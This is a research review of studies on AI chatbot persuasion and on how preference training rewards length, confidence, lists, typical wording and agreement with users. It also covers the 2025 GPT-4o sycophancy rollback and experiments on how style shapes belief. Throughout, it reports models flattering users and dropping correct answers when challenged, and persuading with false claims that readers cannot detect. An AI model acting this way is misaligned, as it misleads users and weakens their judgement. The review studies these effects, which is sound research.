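Other experiments have found no advantage for AI conversation. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tried to move Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale on immigration. One group chatted with GPT-4o, a second chatted with another participant who could earn $1 for persuading them, and a third read a page of text. The chatbot, the human persuaders and the page all had the same ten arguments, five for each side.

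The three methods didn't differ significantly. Readers of the static text moved furthest towards the middle, followed by those who chatted with the AI. The change in the human group was small enough to be chance. Participants enjoyed the AI conversation most and felt that it addressed their concerns best, but neither feeling predicted a change of opinion once Walter took learning and trust into account. The experiment had fewer than 300 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest difference. Every group also received some form of persuasion, so some of the movement may have been ordinary drift between the two ratings.

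*How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a larger test by Argyle and colleagues (2025) with nearly 3,700 American adults. A language model argued against each participant's views on immigration or school teaching through a single generic paragraph, a message tailored to the participant's background, a six-turn debate, or an interview that encouraged participants to persuade themselves. Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the generic paragraph did as well as the other formats. The researchers checked that every version contained the same core facts and claims, and they detected no added effect from conversation or personal tailoring.

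In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with campaign videos. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than ads of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

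### Persuaders, topics or the amount of information

These ties seem to conflict with the AI's clear win in the 2026 study. Weak human opponents can't explain that win, because the AI's lead was largest against ordinary people, and Walter's persuaders were ordinary participants with a $1 incentive.

The topic doesn't explain the conflict either. The AI outperformed humans on all ten of the UK issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. On college tuition, the same Yale group first found a tie and later a clear AI lead. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video.

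The amount of information fits the results better. The chatbots that tied with campaign videos wrote a median of 258 or 281 words per conversation, and those that beat the videos wrote 614. The AI that beat the debaters wrote about 1,900. In Walter's experiment, where everyone drew on one short list, the AI conversations contained a median of five arguments. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that in an earlier study of 19 models, conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than single messages and had room for many more claims.

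Other differences between the studies could be responsible. The models improved, and the instructions changed. The earlier Yale prompts told Claude to use simple language, listen and build rapport, while the later ones told models either just to persuade or to persuade with information. The goals also differed, because Walter's chatbot tried to move people toward the middle rather than to one side.

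Telling a model to use information doesn't reliably make it more persuasive, which counts against a simple rule that more information is better. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues randomly gave each model either a plain instruction to persuade or the instruction to use information, which had worked best in the 19-model study. The information prompt reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. It raised the effect of the Claude, Gemini and Grok models by 0.7 to 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. This evidence is indirect, because an instruction to use information is not the same as a count of the claims a model made.

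The other result comes from Walter, who found that each additional argument in an AI conversation was associated with slightly less movement towards the middle. Walter's explanation is that the extra arguments contained little that was new. A driver who has already heard that the charge would reduce traffic, for example, learns little from hearing it three more times. People who said they had learned something moved more, especially if they trusted the source. Another possible explanation is that stubborn participants drew more arguments out of the chatbot.

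### Density as a trained habit

Someone who blames post-training can accept all this and still argue that post-training produces the claims. If raters reward detail, filling a response with claims may be another way to make it sound right, and it may persuade readers because they can't check them.

The 2026 study supports the point about checking. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' sense of having learned a lot, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. Predictions based only on the accurate claims explained 75% of the variation between groups, compared with 89% for predictions based on all claims. In Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*,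 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson compares the tactic to the "Gish gallop", a debating trick named after the creationist Duane Gish, in which a speaker makes claims faster than an opponent can sort the true from the false.

Defenders of the information view have a good answer to the first part of the objection. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive, even though humans don't go through post-training. The researchers had also told the AI to provide information, so the 37 claims don't measure its default behavior. Even if post-training is the reason a chatbot offers a dozen facts about the charge, those facts could still be what changes the driver's mind.

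Proponents of this view have less of an answer to the objection that false claims may persuade as well as true ones. If they do, the evidence supports the view that content changes minds, but not the more hopeful view that people follow good evidence. Wen and colleagues describe an evaluator who accepted an answer because of its invented statistics. That case fits both the polish and the information explanations, since this research would count those statistics as information. Counting the claims a model makes in response to the same prompt before and after RLHF would show how much of the density of claims comes from that training.

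### Paid attention and everyday use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. Outside a study, a campaign first has to get people to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues tried this with advertisements on Meta's platforms. Even with an offer of $1 for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement sent the chatbot at least two messages.

They then estimated what it would cost to change one person's mind. Recruiting unpaid participants through Meta cost $3.68 per conversation. After five weeks, the policy effect in their experiment had shrunk to about five percentage points, or one person in 20, so each lasting change would cost about $74. Paying people $1 reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced it to $48. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives a range of $48 to $75 from the journal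 version. The estimate for video ads was $100.

The ranking depends on the researchers' assumption that ads would have only 1% of their survey effect in the real world, while chatbots would keep all of theirs. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. Using 14% lowers the ads' cost to about $7 per person persuaded, far below the chatbots' cost. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect. They also call these people "persuaded voters", although the experiment measured opinions on a policy, not votes.

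Later evidence also suggests that attention is scarce. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters and got replies from 1.7% of them. It also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated ads and did worse than the polls had predicted. The ad result is weak evidence about chatbots, because ads aren't conversations and many other things affect an election.

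The cost of finding an audience matters less for a chatbot that people already use. Nobody has to pay for an advertisement to reach a driver who asks ChatGPT whether the charge is a good idea. But the driver may read one answer and leave, and the model normally isn't instructed to persuade anyone. The experiments measured long conversations with a chatbot that was arguing for one side, so they don't show how far an ordinary answer moves opinion. They also don't show whether the small effect that remains after several months would grow if the driver kept coming back with more questions.

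## What human preferences reward in a text

A chatbot may fill its answers with claims, use headings and sound confident because raters chose answers that did. What raters reward is hard to establish because good answers often differ in style from bad ones. A careful answer may be longer than a careless one, for example, and a rater who picks it may be responding to the care rather than the length. To show that preference training rewards style apart from quality, researchers have to compare equally good answers, or change one feature and keep the rest the same. They have tried this with length, assertiveness, agreement with the user, familiar phrasing and layout.

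### Length

Researchers noticed early on that RLHF makes answers longer, and most dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause by training small Llama models on three sets of preferences. The first came from people comparing answers to general questions, the second from upvotes on the technical site Stack Exchange, and the third from a language model instructed to write both the better and the worse answers.

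| Source of preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | Share of the score gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 55.7% | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Upvotes | 59.6% | 203, 257 | 53% |
| Language model | 63.1% | 59, 94 | 27% |

To calculate the last column, the researchers grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after RLHF within each band. For the model trained on human choices, almost all of the improvement came from writing longer answers.

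They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content and gave the highest score to answers of a set length. Models trained this way beat the SFT model in 56 to 64% of comparisons, and ordinary RLHF did about as well (58 to 63%). However, language models judged these comparisons and may themselves favour long answers. The length-only training also changed more than length, since on two of the three datasets its answers beat the longest of eight SFT answers despite being shorter.

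The human raters had only a mild preference for length, but the reward model fitted to their choices relied on it heavily. Its scores correlated with length at 0.72, and most of its confident errors favored the longer answer. Removing the length imbalance from the Stack Exchange data produced a model that wrote shorter answers than the SFT model, and the judges preferred its answers to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. The same change did not work on the other two datasets.

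People may prefer longer answers partly because they have room for more information. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of information. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature was exaggerated, for example by padding a short answer with redundant phrases. The model then rewrote each exaggerated answer into a plain version, so that both answers in a pair were the model's rewrites. People compared 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

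Reward models and AI judges chose the padded answer about 60% of the time. Across the five features, a reward model tended to choose the exaggerated versions (a correlation of +0.36), while people tended slightly to reject them (−0.12). Part of the preference for exaggeration that seems to come from human raters comes from the models that imitate them.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

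Even with an accurate reward model, training can make a chatbot nearly always do something that raters only mildly prefer. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the SFT model writes long and short answers equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two answers' scores differ by the log of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.405/β).

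| β | Odds of a long answer | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, but with β at 0.1 it almost never gives short answers. The result is the same whether every rater leans slightly towards long answers or 60% of raters always want them and 40% never do. In the second case, with β at 0.1, the 40% would almost never get the short answers they prefer.

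The calculation assumes that answers come in only two lengths, that the reward model reproduces the raters' preference exactly, that the extra score for length is the same for every prompt, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions fully. A reward model that exaggerates the preference would raise the share, and stopping training early would keep it lower. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

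When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty coefficient β from 0.04 to 0.12, the average answer to the general questions fell from 230 tokens to 120. Length hardly changed on the other two datasets, so a stronger penalty doesn't reliably shorten answers.

### Assertiveness

A confident tone can make an answer seem more accurate than it is. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if they barely knew the subject, or with authority. The tasks included summarising news articles and writing how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate true error rates.

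The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in the assertive answers. They marked more errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality ratings, but a good answer may strike people as assertive, and Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which way the effect runs. The error counts are stronger evidence because the researchers set the tone themselves.

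Asking raters to judge accuracy separately may not solve the problem. In another part of the study, the researchers showed people a response that the model had written to a different prompt. The response was irrelevant but no less factual, yet people marked more factual errors in it. Their low opinion of the answer made them judge it less accurate, and a high opinion could presumably make them judge an answer more accurate. Factual errors also lowered the overall quality score much less than a refusal to answer did.

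The evidence that RLHF itself makes models more assertive is weak. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. But the models also differed in size and training data, and Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary. Both models are also several generations old.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data and tried to work out what the raters had been choosing. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the raters' choices from the labels:

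P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ))

- φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they don't differ.
- αᵢ is the weight of that feature, estimated from the raters' choices.
- Σ adds up the results for all 23 features.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap split into parts. It predicted 71.3% of the choices in data the researchers had set aside, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same collection. No single feature changed the chance that a response was chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest.

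Raters also rewarded truthfulness. The two rewards conflict only when the user is wrong, and then the outcome depends on whether the rater notices.

Sharma and colleagues found that such agreement was common in the assistants of 2023. When a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The link to preference training was mixed, because optimising answers more strongly against Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and decreased others.

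In the later experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more sycophantic of two rewritten answers only about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time. However, the human raters were judging replies to opinions they hadn't expressed, and people may enjoy agreement more when the opinion is their own. The sycophantic answers were also blatant, with one beginning "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The result still matters for training because developers now get many of their comparisons from language models, and a judge with this bias would reward flattery that people don't particularly want.

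*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a review by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), finds that research on sycophancy doesn't examine how people perceive it. Tests that count how often a model changes its answer after an objection, for example, don't measure whether users see the change as flattery, politeness or honest doubt.

### Familiar phrasing

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this preference enters the training data and makes chatbots repetitive. They call it typicality bias, and they measure how typical an answer is by how likely a base model would be to write it. Their model of the reward has three parts:

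r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

- r_true is how good the answer y really is as a reply to the prompt x.
- π_ref is the probability that the base model gives to the answer.
- α is the extra credit for typical text.
- ε is noise.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. Typicality predicted helpfulness even though the two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, which suggests that raters cared about more than correctness. The estimate was 0.57 when typicality was measured with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5.

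Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. An answer in familiar language may be clearer, and a rater who finds it more helpful for that reason isn't making a mistake. The estimate shows that raters reward something associated with typical wording, but part of what they reward may be a real benefit to the reader.

Putting this reward into the training objective raises each answer's starting probability to the power 1 + α/β, apart from any difference in true quality. Suppose a base model uses one of two equally good story openings 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7, and the trained model uses the first opening 94% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the estimate of α comes from likelihoods per token, while the formula applies to whole answers.

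Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one. On creative writing tasks, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and restored about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The trained models could still write in other ways but rarely did unless asked.

### Layout, jargon and vagueness

Raters like lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one answer had list formatting, the raters chose it 65.5% of the time. People and reward models also strongly preferred the list in the rewritten pairs, where the researchers tried to change only the layout. This is evidence against the explanation that raters chose lists because better answers contained more of them. Reward models disagreed with the human majority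 on only about 15% of the rewritten pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features. Layout is therefore the clearest case of raters rewarding style for its own sake, although a list may also help a reader find things.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) cites earlier work on bold type and emoji in which slight biases in the preference data led to large changes in a model's behaviour.

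Jargon and vagueness followed a different pattern. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, reward models favoured jargon and vague answers much more than people did, and their choices differed from the majority's more than half the time. One vague answer read that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being", while the plain version explained how exercise reduces one kind of fat. Here the reward models scored many loose claims above a few specific ones. This is one way preference training could fill answers with claims, even if readers would rather have fewer and better ones.

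The researchers then gave reward models extra training pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their results on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But disagreement rose by four to five percentage points for lists and sycophancy.

### The word-overuse experiment

Chatbots have favourite words, of which "delve" is the best known. Juzek and Ward tested whether raters are responsible. They first had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, the base model and the post-trained one, continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The post-trained model used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with four for the base model. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51. "Radar" also rose sharply, but because a few of the abstracts were about radar. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly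 more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

This comparison covers all of post-training, so the researchers had to test raters' taste separately. They had the post-trained model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. They scored each version by adding up the weights of its words. A word's weight was its percentage increase between the two models, divided by 1,000, so each use of "nuanced" added 8.3 points and a common word such as "of" added almost nothing. They discarded versions that contained "delve" or other notorious chatbot words, which participants might recognise. They chose 30 pairs with large gaps in score. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones 1.7 points and 104 words.

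AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so the researchers recruited 400 people from countries there where English is an official or widely used language. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Their average age was 30, and their pay worked out to $15 an hour. Each person saw 20 of the pairs and chose the abstract they preferred overall in each. Five other items tested their attention and command of English.

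Nearly half of the participants failed the quality checks. The researchers removed 11 people who had completed too few items, 158 who had missed instructions, hidden in the text, to click a certain button, and 18 who had answered too fast to have read the abstracts. That left 4,039 ratings, or about 135 per pair.

Participants chose the abstract with more of the typical chatbot words 52.4% of the time. A chi-squared test against an even split gave a p-value below 0.01, but the test assumes that ratings are independent, and each person gave up to 20. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts. Its reported figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points, so an even split remains possible. The much smaller p-value they report for this model doesn't rule out an even split, because it appears to come from comparing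 the estimate with zero instead of 50%.

When the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the remaining pairs. Perhaps the word stood out, as "delve" now does. But these pairs had some of the largest gaps in score, so the result also suggests that the score is a poor guide to what raters like. The weight for "nuanced" is based on only one or two uses by the base model. The model also wrote each abstract afresh, so the two in a pair could differ in their sentences and details as well as in the listed words.

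If the preference is real, training could amplify it enough to matter. Under the assumptions of the length example, with β at 0.1, a 52.4% preference would turn an even split into 72% to 28%. That multiplies the odds by about 2.6, but "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. Either training amplified the preference far more than this, or another part of post-training contributed.

Juzek and Ward leave open why raters would favour such words. Raters tend to be young, which may matter because most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived. Some commentators have suggested that the words are more common in the English that raters speak, but follow-up research hasn't confirmed this. Anyone skimming an unfamiliar abstract may also take certain words as a sign of quality.

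### Grammar

The changes extend to grammar, where raters are less likely to notice what they are choosing. The main evidence comes from *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart et al., 2025), which compared 66 language features and found many participial clauses in post-trained models. Those models also used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation") about 1.5 to 2 times as often as people. GPT-4o used agentless passives, which don't name who acted, about half as often as people.

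Overall, the post-trained models write in a dense, noun-heavy style, even in kinds of writing where people are more relaxed. The base models wrote more like people, so post-training probably caused much of the difference. This doesn't show that raters prefer nominalisations, because nobody in this study asked people to choose between sentences that differed only in their use of them.

Typicality bias cannot fully explain these findings. If training only favoured whatever a base model was most likely to write, the resulting prose should be less varied but still ordinary. A participial clause in every other sentence isn't ordinary, so some other preference or an earlier stage of training must also be adding features.

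### Style control on a public leaderboard

Style also affects which models people think are best. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes, using a Bradley-Terry model with one score for each chatbot. In August 2024, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang of the site's team introduced a correction called style control:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + Σ γₖzₖ)))

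- sA and sB are the strengths of the two chatbots.
- zₖ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, which is either length or the number of headings, lists or bold phrases.
- γₖ is the weight of that feature, estimated from the same votes as the strengths.

The differences are relative, so 300 tokens against 100 counts the same as 600 against 200. Suppose one chatbot wins 64% of its votes against another, a gap of 0.575 in log-odds. If its longer answers account for 0.405 of that gap, the remaining 0.17 reflects its strength. It would then win about 54% of votes when the two answers had the same length and layout.

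Length had by far the largest weight. After the correction for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Some of the smaller models had ranked high partly because their answers were long and heavily formatted.

Style control can also correct too much. If a chatbot's answers are longer because they explain more, the length term removes some of the credit for the explanation. Style control can also correct too little, because the formula has no term for flattery or a confident tone.

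### The GPT-4o rollback and later changes

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 is the clearest case of these incentives in a commercial product. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything they wrote. The company then published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It later said it would add such tests and treat behaviour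 problems as a reason to block a release.

This explanation comes from the company itself, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed, but it describes the mechanism that the experiments suggest. Like a rater's choice, a button press records whether a person liked an answer at the time, and the person pressing the button is also the one receiving the praise.

OpenAI's later changes show how hard it is to find a tone that suits everyone. In August 2025, it reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies in less than 6% of cases on a targeted test, down from 14.5% for the earlier model. Users then complained that GPT-5 was cold, and within days the company made it warmer with small touches such as "Good question". In November, it released GPT-5.1 with a warmer default and a wider choice of personalities, and it later added settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and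 lists. Users who don't share the average rater's taste can use these settings to get a different style.

Models' tendency to give up an answer when a user objects has proved harder to remove than their warm openings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families at successive stages of training. The base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every post-trained version sometimes did. When the user suggested an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Some of the post-trained versions had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, so raters' choices can't be the only cause.

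## Does style change belief when the content stays the same?

The most direct way to test whether polish or information persuades people is to give readers the same claims in two styles. The smoother version should change more minds if polish persuades people, but the two versions should do about equally well if only the information matters.

Experiments have shown that style can affect whether people believe a single claim and whether they trust its source, but there is much less evidence that it changes their opinions. If a chatbot tells a driver that a charge for entering the city centre would cut traffic by 15%, the driver could believe the figure, come to trust the chatbot or change sides on the charge, and any of these can happen without the others.

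### Ease of reading

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether the colour of a statement affects whether people believe it. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half naming well-known cities and half naming obscure ones. Each statement appeared on a white screen in either a highly visible colour, such as red, or a less visible one, such as yellow. The students judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones more often. The colour of a sentence has no bearing on where Osorno is, so the experiment cleanly separates style from content.

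The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a statement. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because the two tend to go together in everyday life. In one experiment, participants went through a learning phase that changed this relationship, and afterwards they were less likely to judge easy statements true than hard ones. In another, participants learned that statements in easy-to-read colours tended to be false, and then applied the lesson to statements that were easy because they had seen them before. People could therefore learn to distrust smooth text, although chatbot users often don't find out which answers were wrong.

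The colour effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. In a meta-analysis of 70 studies, Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found that repeating a statement had a larger effect, about 0.49. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes the hypothesis that contrast also matters, so that a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several difficult ones. If that is right, a chatbot whose answers are all equally easy to read would gain less credibility from its clarity than a single plain sentence in a difficult contract would.

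Daniel Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) found that needlessly long words make an author seem less intelligent. In one experiment, he replaced the long words in dissertation abstracts with shorter synonyms, and readers rated the simpler versions' authors as more intelligent. A hard-to-read font also lowered the ratings, even though the words were the same.

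The two findings agree because long words and faint colours both make text harder to read, and readers judge the text or its author less favourably as a result. But Reber and Schwarz asked readers whether a claim was true, while Oppenheimer asked them about its author.

For chatbots, the prediction is mixed. Headings and short lists may make an answer easier to take in, but post-trained models also write dense, noun-heavy sentences, which may make it harder. A reader might trust an answer to the driver's question less if it says "the implementation of a congestion mitigation framework" than if it says "charging people to drive in". This research gives reason to expect that readers will trust easy wording more, but not impressive wording.

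### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, tested explanations that language models wrote for their own answers. Participants read a model's answer and explanation for a multiple-choice or short-answer question, then estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answer, even when the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate, and didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

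This is an effect on belief in a claim, and it fits the worry that raters reward length and that readers then mistake length for quality. But a longer explanation may contain more reasons, and a reader who finds four reasons more convincing than one is responding partly to information. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would have had to pad the explanations with words that added no claims.

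The same work also suggests that rewording an explanation can add useful information that the model's default wording leaves out. When the researchers rewrote the explanations so that their wording matched how confident the model was, readers overestimated its accuracy less and got better at spotting wrong answers.

### Confidence and hedging

Expressed confidence is hard to classify as either style or content. "The charge will cut traffic" and "the charge may cut traffic" differ by one word, but the second makes a weaker claim. If the writer chose "may" for a reason, it is sensible for readers to be less convinced that the charge will cut traffic. Confident wording misleads people when it is unrelated to how likely the claim is to be true.

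In an early experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had participants answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, mainly because they followed fewer of the engine's wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Both kinds of hedge express about the same doubt, so any real difference between their effects would come from the phrasing.

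*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the ideal test by varying information and confidence separately. In the study, 304 Americans each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. They set a slider between 0% (certainly false, or completely disagree) and 100% (certainly true, or completely agree) before and after reading an AI response. They couldn't choose 50%, so they had to take a side.

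There were six kinds of response, combining two levels of detail with three levels of confidence. Detailed responses had more facts, statistics and cited sources than brief ones. The wording was hesitant ("might", "possibly"), moderately confident or highly confident ("clearly", "proven"). For example, one hesitant response to a question about the 2016 Olympics said that the location "might be Rio de Janeiro" and cited an encyclopedia.

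Wu and colleagues measured two kinds of change. A belief switch is a change of side, and a belief shift is any movement of the slider towards or away from the AI's position.

Both detail and confidence affected belief. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone produced the most change. Highly confident responses also shifted people's slider ratings, but were less effective at getting them to change sides. This is direct evidence that tone matters, and evidence against the idea that the most confident answer is the most persuasive. Perhaps a very confident tone strengthens the views of people who already lean towards the AI's position and puts off those who don't, but the main result doesn't establish that.

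Participants also moved away from the AI's position in a surprisingly large number of trials, and this was more common when the AI expressed low confidence. They had often misunderstood which side the AI was on. Some of the effect of tone may therefore come from whether readers can tell what a response claims, rather than from how sure it sounds.

The experiment covers opinions as well as facts, so it is the best evidence here that style can change an opinion. But each participant read only one short comment on each topic and answered again immediately. The type of task also affected how much people changed their answers, so a combined result for the two tasks can't be applied directly to opinions.

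Other studies that Wu and colleagues review suggest that hedging doesn't always make a source less trusted. In one, users were more likely to check an answer when it contained a phrase like "I'm not sure". In another, well-judged expressions of uncertainty led to greater trust, satisfaction and performance than overconfidence did. If a chatbot admits doubt about the traffic figure, readers might believe that figure less but trust the chatbot's next answer more.

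### Rewriting the same claims

Few experiments appear to rewrite the same claims in plainer, warmer or more confident prose and then measure belief. Researchers more often ask how a text comes across. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), participants compared a person's statement of a scientific finding with a language model's version of the same claim, and said which communicated it more confidently. They didn't know that a model had written one of the texts. Before starting, each had to agree with the majority on at least four of five practice pairs, which would have screened out people who interpret tone in unusual ways. This design can show whether a model's rewriting changes how certain a finding sounds, but not whether readers then believe the finding.

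*Lost Before Translation* (2026) comes closer to answering this question. Its participants read cautious or assertive texts about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after the texts had passed through a chain of language models. They rated the versions from the chain as more credible, trustworthy and convincing, by half a point to a full point on a seven-point scale. They also thought the level of confidence in those versions was more appropriate, even for the cautious text, which had become more assertive although the evidence about sweeteners was the same.

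Readers found the texts more credible, but their intentions didn't change to match. The models may have dropped or altered details as they passed the texts on, so we can't attribute the higher ratings to wording alone.

### Agreement and warmth

Sycophancy also mixes content with style, because a chatbot can tell users that they are right either warmly or coldly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often models take the user's side. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that the poster was in the wrong in each case, but eleven models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

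They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that said they were either right or wrong. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how the affirmed group's ratings differed from the other group's.

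| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had been told in the reply that they were wrong, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been affirmed.

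Participants also trusted the affirming model more. In the first and third experiments, they rated it 6 to 8% higher on competence and 6 to 9% higher on integrity, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In all three experiments, they rated its replies 9 to 15% higher on quality. Participants' judgement of themselves changed too, but this was only partly a change of mind. They may have thought they were right from the start, and the chatbot either strengthened or challenged that view.

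The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't separate these possibilities. Some of the gap may come from people who became more willing to apologise because a chatbot had told them they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval.

These results are mainly about content. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the affirming replies in the first experiment were GPT-4o's own answers to the four posts. For the comparison, GPT-4o rewrote them to give the opposite verdict, using the Reddit users' arguments but keeping its original style. The two kinds of reply therefore had a similar style but different verdicts and reasons. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

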